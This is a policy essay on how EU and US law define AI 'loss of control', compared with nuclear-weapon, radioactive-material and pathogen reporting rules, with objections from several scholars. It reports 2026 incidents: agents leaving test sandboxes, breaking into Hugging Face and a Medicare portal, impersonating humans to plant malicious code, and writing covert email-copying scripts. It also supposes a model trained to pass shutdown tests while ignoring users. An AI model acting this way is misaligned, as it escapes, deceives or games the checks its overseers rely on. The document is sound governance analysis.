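The strongest objection to a vague term is that companies will choose the reading that suits them. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to believe that a failed stop instruction is an ordinary bug rather than a loss of control. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), makes a related point. Its signatories, who include Stuart Russell, warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

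Candour may also put a developer at a disadvantage. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said a company that describes its own system as very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her advice is sensible, but it gives companies a reason to avoid describing their systems that way. A developer that interprets loss of control broadly will find more of it in its models than a rival that interprets it narrowly, and may look more dangerous as a result.

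Vagueness can also lead to too many reports, because a cautious company that is unsure whether it must report an incident may do so to be safe. The code makes this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If hundreds of companies reported every chatbot that disobeyed an instruction, officials might overlook a serious incident. There is little sign of this so far. Virkkunen said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, a problem that a clearer definition would not solve.

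Uneven enforcement is a more political problem. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Commission fined an American company for exceeding a published limit, it could answer him by pointing to the number. Answering him would be harder if the case depended on whether a model was "reliably" under control, particularly if a European developer had interpreted the word just as loosely and escaped a fine.

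A precise limit creates a different problem, because a developer could meet it without making a model much easier to control. If the EU allowed a model to ignore at most 1% of stop instructions, a developer could train the model on the exact wording used in the test. The model might then stop every time an evaluator typed "stop" but carry on when a user typed "wait, that's the wrong folder".

Precise limits also go out of date. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The people who led the drafting of the code wrote, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy, that only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when the Act was passed, and they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

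The drafters gave similar reasons for flexible wording throughout the code. In the introductory paragraphs, they cited the rapid pace of AI development, described working out how best to make models safe as an evolving challenge, and asked readers to interpret the duties in light of their purpose. They also recommended a review about every two years, emergency updates in rare cases, and continuous guidance from the AI Office.

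Industry objected to the burden of the code at least as much as to its vagueness. In February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft requirements unworkable and technically unfeasible. When Meta refused to sign the final text that July, he cited legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. More precise duties would reduce the legal uncertainty but might be even harder to meet.

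The code gives figures for security but none for loss of control, so the fast pace of AI does not fully explain the omission. It requires a company's security to resist outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A real group could be larger, but the figures give engineers something to plan for. The drafters could have described a standard shutdown test in similar detail.

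Another part of the code already contains a compromise. Companies have a vague duty to assign clear responsibility for managing risk, but the code presumes they have met it if they take certain listed steps. The AI Office could treat control the same way by publishing the general form of a shutdown test, keeping the exact tasks secret and replacing them every few months. It would then presume that a model that passed was reliably under control unless there was evidence to the contrary. A company could still use a different method if it justified it. Officials would still need to use their judgement in strange cases, such as the agent that trains its own successor.

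### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that, besides imposing fines, the Commission can ask for access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions and expects to use its stronger powers when discussions are not enough.

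The first formal requests for information went out in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, so the widely reported number of recipients is a poor guide to how many faced questions on loss of control. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

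The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The replies arrived on 24 November, and no company had yet received a penalty, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

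Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI before the end of 2026 or in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal dispute so far is whether the Act applies to tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. But Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from a model's *development*, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to do so. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they meant to test their models in isolation, even though the models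 reached real computers.

The Commission has begun to use the term for these events. On 9 October it called a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models", according to its *AI scientific panel* page. This use fits the broad reading, since people regained control in every case the companies had disclosed. But a description of a meeting is not a legal interpretation, and a company could not rely on it in court.

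Officials could also treat the Hugging Face case as cyber offence, another risk in the code. Experts cited in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* thought the case illustrated both cyber offence and loss of control. The code's entry on cyber offence concerns a model that enables large-scale attacks, which fits a human hacker with an AI tool better than agents that nobody told to attack. But officials could probably show more easily that a company had underestimated its model's hacking abilities than that it had lost reliable control.

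Staff numbers may limit how many such judgements the AI Office can make. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety shortly before the new powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The code's lead drafters had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. A small office could check many companies against the same number if the rule were precise, but under the present wording its staff must read each company's scenarios, tiers and justifications and decide whether its idea of control is good enough.

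## How nuclear and biosafety rules define losing control

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian users of radioactive material, has a 1991 rule on reporting "loss of control". The NRC's reporting rules do not define the phrase, but a hospital can apply them without deciding what control means, because they cover only the material on its own licence and specify the radiation dose that makes an event reportable. US rules on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens are similarly specific, though a bomb or a virus behaves very differently from an AI system.

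### Nuclear weapons

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, a US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. Scholars of nuclear command often call the "always" part *positive control*, which fails if a missile stays in its silo after a valid launch order. They often call the "never" part *negative control*, which fails if a rogue crew is able to launch a missile.

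The two aims conflict. A coded lock makes a stolen weapon harder to use, but it also adds one more thing that can go wrong for a legitimate crew during an attack. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system favoured "always". If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and found no working link to the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a bunker. This made retaliation more certain, but a false alarm during a communications failure could have given one official the power to start a nuclear war.

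The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines *use control* as measures that "allow the authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use" of nuclear weapons. These two aims can conflict. A company with an AI agent faces a similar conflict, because it wants the agent to carry out every legitimate instruction and do nothing else. If a person has to approve each step, the agent will do less harm but also less work. The EU code's phrase "reliably direct" covers both aims without ranking them.

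Weapon designers deal with the conflict partly by setting numerical limits for "never". Before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a million per accident, such as a plane crash. A *stronglink*, which works like a combination lock, keeps power from the firing system until a person enters a unique signal that the weapon cannot store. A *weaklink* is a part the weapon cannot explode without. It fails early in a fire, so the weapon should stop working before the stronglink fails.

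The Department's security standard also lists preventing "loss of control of nuclear weapons" as an objective, separately from preventing unauthorised detonation. Stealing a bomb would therefore cause a loss of control even if the thief could not detonate it. If guards fail to keep intruders out, they must regain control immediately. The duty falls on whoever has *custody*, which the Department defines as responsibility for controlling the movement and transfer of a weapon and access to it.

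The US armed forces grade nuclear events with code words. In the Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026), the most urgent is NUCFLASH, for an event that could create a risk of nuclear war. An old copy of Wikipedia's *United States military nuclear incident terminology* uses Broken Arrow for an accident and Empty Quiver for a theft. Dull Sword covers minor incidents, including faults that could make a weapon unready for use. The scale therefore covers failures of both requirements for nuclear weapons, that they always work when ordered and are never used without authorization.

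Bent Spear falls between these and refers to a significant incident that falls short of an accident. In August 2007, crews at an air base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. The Air Force treated this as a Bent Spear, although nobody was hurt and the warheads never left American hands.

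Some of the code words depend on the cause of an event, which people may not know at first. In the 1996 film *Broken Arrow*, a pilot fakes an emergency to steal two bombs, so the correct code word is Empty Quiver rather than Broken Arrow. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.10* (2010) addresses this uncertainty by requiring officials to treat every nuclear weapon incident as a hostile act until someone proves otherwise. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Anthropic would have had to treat its models' break-ins as misbehaviour until it had shown that the test setup was to blame.

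Commanders also have little time to report. The first Air Force commander to learn of a reportable event must report it without waiting for more information or checking whether another unit has done so. The Marine Corps allows 15 minutes for events of national interest, according to *Operations Event/Incident Reporting (OPREP-3)* from the unofficial guide Semper Admin Portal.

### Radioactive material

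The NRC's deadlines for reporting missing civilian material depend mainly on how much is missing and how dangerous it is. *Subpart M—Reports* (1991), in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the general rules. eCFR's *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* (1987) sets stricter rules for material that could go into a nuclear weapon, and eCFR's *Reporting of events* sets stricter rules for large shipments. Where the threshold varies by substance, the table uses caesium-137, a common medical and industrial source, as the example.

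| Event | Threshold | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, theft or attempted theft of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 | Any amount, if the licence holder has at least one gram | 1 hour |
| A category 1 shipment goes missing | 2,700 curies of caesium-137 | 1 hour |
| A category 2 shipment goes missing | 27 curies of caesium-137 | 4 hours |
| Lost or stolen material could expose the public | 10 millicuries of caesium-137 | Immediately |
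| Smaller amounts are still missing | More than 100 microcuries of caesium-137 | 30 days |
| "Loss of control" of material | It may cause a dose above 5 rems within 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Any event involving licensed material | It may cause a dose of 25 rems or more | Immediately |

The shipment figures come from the North Carolina health department's *Guidance for determining if 10A NCAC 15 .1700 applies*. The two smaller caesium figures are 1,000 times and 10 times a base quantity in eCFR's *Quantities of Licensed Material Requiring Labeling*. The base is 10 microcuries for caesium-137 and 0.001 for plutonium-239, so 1 microcurie of missing plutonium-239 can be as urgent as 10,000 microcuries of missing caesium-137.

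The NRC also has a method for mixtures. Suppose a box containing 6 millicuries of caesium-137 and 0.5 millicuries of cobalt-60 disappears from a hospital. The thresholds for an immediate report are 10 millicuries and 1 millicurie, so neither substance reaches its own. But the hospital must add the fractions:

6/10 + 0.5/1 = 1.1

The total is above 1, so the hospital must phone the NRC at once if the box could expose the public.

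These numbers are only partly scientific. The NRC calculated the base quantities from limits on how much radioactive material a worker may take in, rounded each to a power of ten, and "arbitrarily" (its word) kept them between 0.001 and 1,000 microcuries. The hospital can still look them up in a minute, so the lack of a scientifically exact number is a weak reason for leaving numbers out of an AI rule.

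The rule on loss of control applies even if nobody has received a dose. For example, a technician might find that a radioactive source has fallen out of its shielding in an unlocked shed. If someone standing there could receive more than 5 rems (normally the US annual limit for a radiation worker) in a day, the company must report it within 24 hours.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a broader category, *material out of regulatory control*, for material that authorities should be supervising but are not, either because their controls failed or because they never had any. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium source from a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had left behind when it moved, and four people died. The source was arguably out of regulatory control before the scavengers took it, because nobody was looking after it.

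An AI rule with a similar category would clearly cover a model that had ignored instructions since its release. It is unclear whether the EU code covers such a model, because the code refers to "losing" control.

### Pathogens and containment

*Select agents* are pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin, that the US government considers a severe threat. Under eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss of these agents must immediately tell law enforcement and one of the two federal agencies in charge. It must report the incident even if it has already recovered the material. A written report is due within seven days.

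APHIS and CDC, the two agencies in charge, define loss in their guidance as "failure to account for" an agent. A laboratory that has ten vials in its records but finds only nine must therefore report a loss, even if the tenth is probably in the wrong freezer. Diagnostic laboratories must also report the loss of an agent in a specimen sent to them for testing.

Laboratories must also immediately report a *release*, which means that an agent has got past the primary barriers of the containment area or that a worker has been exposed to it. A virus is still contained if its tube breaks inside a sealed cabinet, but if the tube breaks on the laboratory floor, the virus has passed the primary barrier and the laboratory must report it, even if the room is airtight and nobody falls ill. Because laboratories must report as soon as an agent passes the innermost barrier, officials usually hear about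 a release while the outer barriers are still holding.

The rules rely on *containment* because a virus can't follow instructions. Scientists can only confine or destroy it, so whether it is under control depends mainly on where it is. With AI, people also care about what a system does where it is allowed to be. The coding agent that deleted a company's database never left the systems it had permission to use, so a containment rule would not have covered the deletion.

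Containment is a much better standard for agents under test. Under a rule like the one for viruses, OpenAI would have had to file a report when its staff noticed that agents had got out of the sandbox, without first deciding whether the agents were still under control. Staff noticed this around late May 2026, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### A trigger for AI

These rules are workable because they name an object and someone responsible for it, use triggers that people can observe, distinguish more serious events from less serious ones, and require a report before anyone is harmed.

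| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Radioactive material | Select agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | A weapon or its components | Listed substances | Listed pathogens and toxins |
| Named custodian | The department that has custody | The licence holder | The laboratory that has the agent |
| Observable trigger | An accident or a missing weapon, for example | Missing material or a possible dose | A gap in the inventory, or an agent outside its barrier |
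| Graded severity | Code words | Quantities and doses | Hardly any, since every theft, loss or release is urgent |
| Report before harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California's clause on loss of control names a model and its developer, but it has no clear trigger and applies only after someone has been hurt. A rule for AI with all five features might read:

> The registered holder of a frontier model's weights must notify the authority within one hour of discovering a copy on any machine outside its register, and within 24 hours of discovering a failed attempt to put a copy there, even if no one has been harmed.

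The register would list every machine that may hold a copy, including rented ones. "Frontier model" could have the same meaning as in the state laws.

If a contractor copied a model's weights to a server abroad on Friday night and the company found out at nine on Monday morning, the company would have to report it by ten. It would not need to know what the contractor wanted the model for or whether anyone could still shut the copy down. The deadline would be the same if the model had copied itself, so the company could not delay by arguing about whether the model had evaded anyone.

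An engineer who copied the weights to an unregistered laptop to work at home would also trigger a report, even if she deleted them ten minutes later. Such reports are a nuisance, but laboratories already put up with them when they have to report a missing vial that later turns up. Several in a month would be a sign that the company did not know where its weights were.

The word "copy" is harder to apply. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief willing to accept slightly worse answers might compress each weight to half a byte and take only 500 gigabytes, or take the file in a hundred pieces over several weeks. Regulators could adapt the NRC's method for mixtures by adding up the pieces and requiring a report once they reached, say, 1% of the weights.

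The rule would need an exception for developers that publish their weights, because otherwise every download would be reportable. It would also cover only part of what people mean by loss of control. An agent can break into another company over the internet while its weights stay in place, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would need a separate rule about agents leaving the test environment.

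### Limits of the comparison

Designers of nuclear weapons make a stronglink's signal different from anything that lightning or static electricity could produce. An AI agent, unlike a weapon or lightning, might try one pattern after another until something works, or persuade an operator to enter the signal. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* explains that traditional hazard analysis suits systems that do not learn, adapt or develop new capabilities. A figure such as one in a million per accident would therefore be very hard to justify for an AI agent.

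Nuclear security is a better model than nuclear safety because guards already plan for human adversaries who think ahead. Under the *two-person rule*, at least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. An AI company could require two employees to approve every transfer of model weights. Two AI reviewers built on the same model would be a poor substitute because they might well make the same mistake or collude.

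Theft is also harder to notice when someone copies a company's model weights than when someone steals a bomb, because the original weights stay in place. The draft rule's deadlines run from discovery, so they might never start. Companies would have to monitor what leaves their networks, because an inventory check would not reveal that a file had been copied.

Pathogens are closer to model weights in this respect, because a thief can grow a new culture from a tiny sample. The select agent rules partly reflect this. Most of the rules don't apply to a scientist who has up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin, but there is no such allowance for Ebola virus, which can multiply. The FBI traced the anthrax in the letters that killed five Americans in 2001 to a flask at an army laboratory, though a later scientific review found the evidence inconclusive. If the FBI was right, someone took deadly spores without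 leaving an obvious gap in the inventory.

The draft rule also assumes a registered holder, which AI law does not yet have. The NRC knows who should be keeping track of dangerous material because people need a licence to have it. A licence holder that lost about a microcurie of americium-241 where it might expose the public could have to phone the NRC at once. A household smoke detector contains about the same amount, but its owner needs no licence and can throw it away without telling anyone. Developers do not need a licence to train an AI model either. New York's law provides for registering developers but not copies of their models, which a cloud provider or customer may hold.

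Legislators cannot simply borrow a definition of loss of control from another industry, because Stix and colleagues found that the term's meaning varies between industries and often within them. In cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data, and in the car industry a vehicle turning away from its driver's intended path. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path or a remote pilot no longer being able to command a drone. Defence documents use it for an enemy taking over a weapon and for the loss of secret information. Nuclear regulators use it for both a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, and a missing radioactive source.

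Stix and colleagues conclude that these definitions are of limited use for AI, partly because other industries have not had to deal with a system that might itself cause the loss of control. They are right about the definitions, but the variation seems to cause little trouble in the NRC's rule, where the licence and the dose make the meaning clear enough. A legislature that copied the phrase into an AI law without an equivalent of the 5-rem limit would copy the least useful part of the rule.

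## Objections to loss of control as the governing idea

Loss of control could be the wrong idea to build AI rules around, even with thresholds as precise as the NRC's. Critics have questioned whether people ever had the control they fear losing and whether they should always want it. Others think the idea distracts from companies' choices and from harms already happening.

### Whether people ever had control

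The engineer Edward Lee rejects the belief that people design technology from the top down, which he calls "digital creationism". In *Are We Losing Control?* (Lee, 2021), he borrows the philosopher Alain's example of fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copied the boats that came back, and the bad ones sank before anyone could copy them, so much of the design came from which boats survived. Lee thinks software develops similarly. Engineers make small changes to what others have built, and users decide which products survive. He concludes that people are not losing control of technology because "we can't lose what we don't have".

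Lee also doubts that there is anyone to lose control, because he finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. This objection applies mainly to the civilisation-scale meaning of the term, which assumes that humanity has been deciding its own future.

The incident-scale meaning is less vulnerable to this objection because it concerns control over a particular system. A driver can lose control of a car on an icy road even though nobody planned the whole history of the car. At larger scales, Chin and colleagues reply that control comes in degrees, so people can lose some of it even if they never had full control. Lee accepts that people have some influence, comparing it to the gentle nudges that can turn a supertanker. They would lose some of that influence if AI made laws and incentives less effective.

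Lee's argument is still a useful test for large claims. Anyone who says humanity is losing control should be able to say how much it had before. For example, a government that cannot slow the spread of AI agents may have been just as unable to slow the spread of social media.

He also expects that laws constraining only developers will disappoint. In his view, privacy laws have mostly produced pop-ups and small print, because people give up their privacy even when companies tell them what will happen to their data. He would also educate the public and change users' incentives. However, the comparison with privacy is not very close, since millions of websites collect personal data but only a few companies train the most advanced models.

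### Whether control is always good

Chin and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who questions the assumption that control over AI is good and losing it is bad. People usually admire self-control but condemn one person's control over another, with slavery as the extreme case. If an AI system were a person, keeping control of it might be wrong even though losing control might be dangerous.

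Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons. His concern is partly symbolic, because complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human could represent a wish to dominate people, even if the robot felt nothing. *Why care about AI personhood* takes the possibility of AI persons more seriously and describes persons as having properties such as agency, self-awareness and theory of mind (the ability to understand what others think). It warns that the usual ideas of control and alignment may be "incomplete and/or untenable" if AI systems are persons. None of those properties requires a human appearance, so this argument could apply to a coding agent with no face or voice.

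The philosopher Daniela Vacek replies to Nyholm that people need only limited, though considerable, control over AI. Control of that kind is often acceptable between people. An employer may check an employee's work, for example, but may not choose her religion.

The reply works better for some kinds of control than for others. The EU code refers to the abilities to direct, modify and shut down a model. An employer may direct an employee but could hardly claim a right to rewrite her values while she slept. Retraining an AI person might be roughly equivalent to that. Shutting a model down might resemble dismissal, sedation or death, depending partly on whether the developer kept the weights. If AI systems had moral standing, a law would have to justify each kind of control separately.

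If AI systems had moral standing, people would not have to give up control of them altogether. States quarantine people with dangerous infections, even though those people have moral standing. The state must give its reasons, and a patient can usually challenge them. Moral standing would therefore limit how people control AI more than it would weaken the case for preventing a dangerous loss of control.

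### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing but deny that this must lead to loss of control. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, divides the path to loss of control into two steps: growing capabilities give AI systems power, and that power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to concentrate on the second step, by trying to align systems that are already powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first. For example, a model can write excellent code without having permission to change a bank's accounts.

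They do not reject control, and they predict that it will make up a growing share of human work. They want more attention to methods between trusting a model's own judgement and having a person approve every action. They argue that when a person must approve every action, approval tends to become automatic, or the product tends to lose out to less safe ones. They recommend monitoring, actions that people can undo, and *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

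The disagreement matters because protecting against one danger can make another worse. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, officials can watch those companies more easily, but a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products. Publishing model weights spreads expertise and power, but nobody could recall the copies if the model turned out to be uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody predicted. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they did not choose the word "normal" to make the task sound trivial.

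The incidents of 2026 damaged part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case. In 2025 they had imagined a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and argued that if it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. But OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during the kind of test that should have revealed such behaviour safely. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

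They believe much of their view has held up. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that the incidents are therefore primarily a security problem, although controlling more capable agents will require new research. They also point out that the agents' behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

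This last point is weaker than it looks, because people know only about the incidents that somebody discovered, which are likely to be the ones that agents hid badly. Even then, OpenAI took more than seven weeks to discover the Medicare break-in.

Stuart Russell takes a darker view of the same events. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) quotes him as saying that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, because OpenAI's agents took over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. His description is compatible with calling the attack a security failure, since a company can lose control through poor security. The main dispute is about the future. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good in research on controlling agents than on aligning them, whereas many safety researchers expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to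 reason covertly.

Kapoor and Narayanan's better argument against the frame is that an agent outside human control is not a specific danger. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and defend against each. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a criminal or an escaped agent launched it. But a list of dangers covers only what its writers foresee, and Kapoor and Narayanan's own corrections show that careful authors can easily miss something. Loss of control is still useful as a category for dangers no one has listed yet.

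*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the view that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. The two sides can agree on much legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency, early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection, whatever AI turns out to be. Transparency and incident reporting are also much of what the American state laws require.

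Their objection is stronger against licences for AI development or bans on publishing weights. They argue that a state should not justify restricting freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By late 2026 nobody could reasonably deny that agents sometimes break into other people's computers, but the claim that a superintelligence will escape all human control is still open to reasonable doubt. A government that relied on that claim to ban open models would need a much stronger argument.

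### Companies and their machines

The technology writer Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for headlines but obscures important issues. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made a broader complaint in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They wrote that the harms of AI follow from the acts of the people and companies that deploy it.

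The complaint applies well to the events of summer 2026. A headline like "AI agents escape" leaves out OpenAI's own mistakes and may give readers the impression that the company was merely unlucky.

"Loss of control" is less misleading than "rogue", because it implies that someone had control, or should have had it. If a newspaper reports that a driver lost control of a lorry, readers will probably ask what the driver was doing. The EU code and the American state laws likewise all put their duties on developers. Kapoor and Narayanan use the phrase in their title while arguing that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

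These incidents are also hard to explain without describing what the agents did. Moody himself writes that agents "impersonated humans". He quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on an agent that invented several identities during a cyber test and used them to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. An account of only the institute's decisions would leave out the fake identities, which engineers need to know about to prevent a repeat.

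That case also shows where the objection is right. The institute was testing other companies' models, so a duty that falls only on developers would not reach the organisation that ran the agent. The same gap exists when a public agency comes to rely on AI so heavily that it can no longer judge its own decisions. California's word "evading" creates another problem. It makes the developer's duty depend partly on what the model did, so a company that left an agent completely unsupervised could argue that the agent had not evaded anyone.

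Lee thinks Facebook's users also share responsibility for its design, since the company might have built something different if they had been willing to pay for it. This may explain how such products arise, but it would make a poor rule of liability because no court could collect damages from two billion users.

### Present harms and the EU's list

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they consider. By *speculative* they mean that the true risk may be zero and further evidence could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

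Hugging Face's warning about neglected risks gained weight when the drafters of the EU code removed discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Under the draft, a company could have to study whether its model might copy itself without having to study whether employers using the model would reject more women.

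The best defence of the list is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and discrimination rarely is. An employer can discriminate with a much weaker model or with a spreadsheet. Discrimination often fits better under the Act's rules on high-risk uses and under ordinary equality law. A company could still choose to add it to its own list of systemic risks.

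It also became harder in 2026 to call loss of control speculative, at least in the code's sense of the term, because agents did things that their developers could not reliably prevent. These incidents are much weaker evidence for the catastrophic scenario. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* observed that people first discussed such behaviour as agents getting round safeguards, then began to cite it as evidence that advanced AI may become difficult to control. The article questioned how far the incidents supported this stronger claim.

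A speculative risk can still justify research. Astronomers tracked the asteroid even though its true chance of impact might have been zero, and tracking it cost very little compared with the damage from an impact. Testing models for loss of control could similarly resolve some of the uncertainty, although nobody can calculate the probability of losing control of AI as astronomers can calculate an asteroid's chance of impact.

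It is hard to tell whether loss of control displaced discrimination, because the drafters were also under pressure to reduce the burden on companies and might have dropped discrimination anyway. But critics can reasonably complain about the order in which the EU has acted. The Commission can already fine a developer that neglects loss of control, while the rules on high-risk uses have yet to take effect. A developer's tests of self-replication do little to help an applicant whom a hiring system rejects because of her sex.

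### Accountability, containment and human agency

Instead of loss of control, lawmakers could build AI rules around *accountability*, so that someone has to answer for whatever an AI system does, or *containment*, which means keeping the system inside set boundaries. They could also focus on preserving *human agency*, meaning people's ability to choose their goals and achieve them, which is close to how Chin and colleagues define control.

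The table tests each idea on five cases. The second case comes from an OpenAI disclosure in November 2026, which Hindustan Times reported. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

| Case | Accountability | Containment | Human agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Covers it, since OpenAI would answer for the damage | Covers it once the agents leave the sandbox | Hardly covers it, since most people's choices are unaffected |
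| An agent writes scripts to copy private emails but never runs them | Probably misses it, as nobody has suffered harm | Misses it, as nothing has left the system | Misses it |
| Someone anonymously releases an agent that earns its own keep | Misses it unless someone finds the releaser | Covers the release, but may come too late | Covers it only if the agent starts to limit what people can do |
| A benefits agency can no longer judge its own decisions | Covers it if the law makes the agency answerable | Misses it | Covers it |
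| A ruler uses obedient AI to seize power | Misses it in practice if he controls the courts | Misses it | Covers it |

Accountability deals best with the complaint about companies, and it avoids arguments over whether an agent went rogue or someone misconfigured a test. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs an agent with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to buy a $500 million safeguard that would remove the risk. Blame can also be hard to assign. Lee (2024) argues in *Are We In Control?* that ethical design decisions give little assurance of good results, because technology and society change each other in ways nobody planned.

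Containment is harder to apply to agents that work on the open internet than to agents in a sandbox. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was allowed to be online, so the relevant boundary was around the portal, which OpenAI did not own. A containment rule would have to list every system an agent may enter, and a research agent might visit thousands of websites in a day.

Of the four ideas, only control clearly covers the unused email scripts. Nothing has leaked and nobody has been harmed, but the scripts are a reason to doubt that people can reliably direct the agent. A developer that waited for an escape or for harm would lose the chance to correct the agent beforehand.

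The idea of human agency covers slow dependence on AI and the concentration of power, both of which can happen even when every system works as instructed. But it is too broad to support a legal duty by itself. Factory closures and rent increases can also limit people's choices, and no regulator could supervise all of that. To protect human agency, a legislature would have to name particular decisions that people must remain able to make, such as who receives a disability benefit, and require a particular body to show that its staff could still make them.
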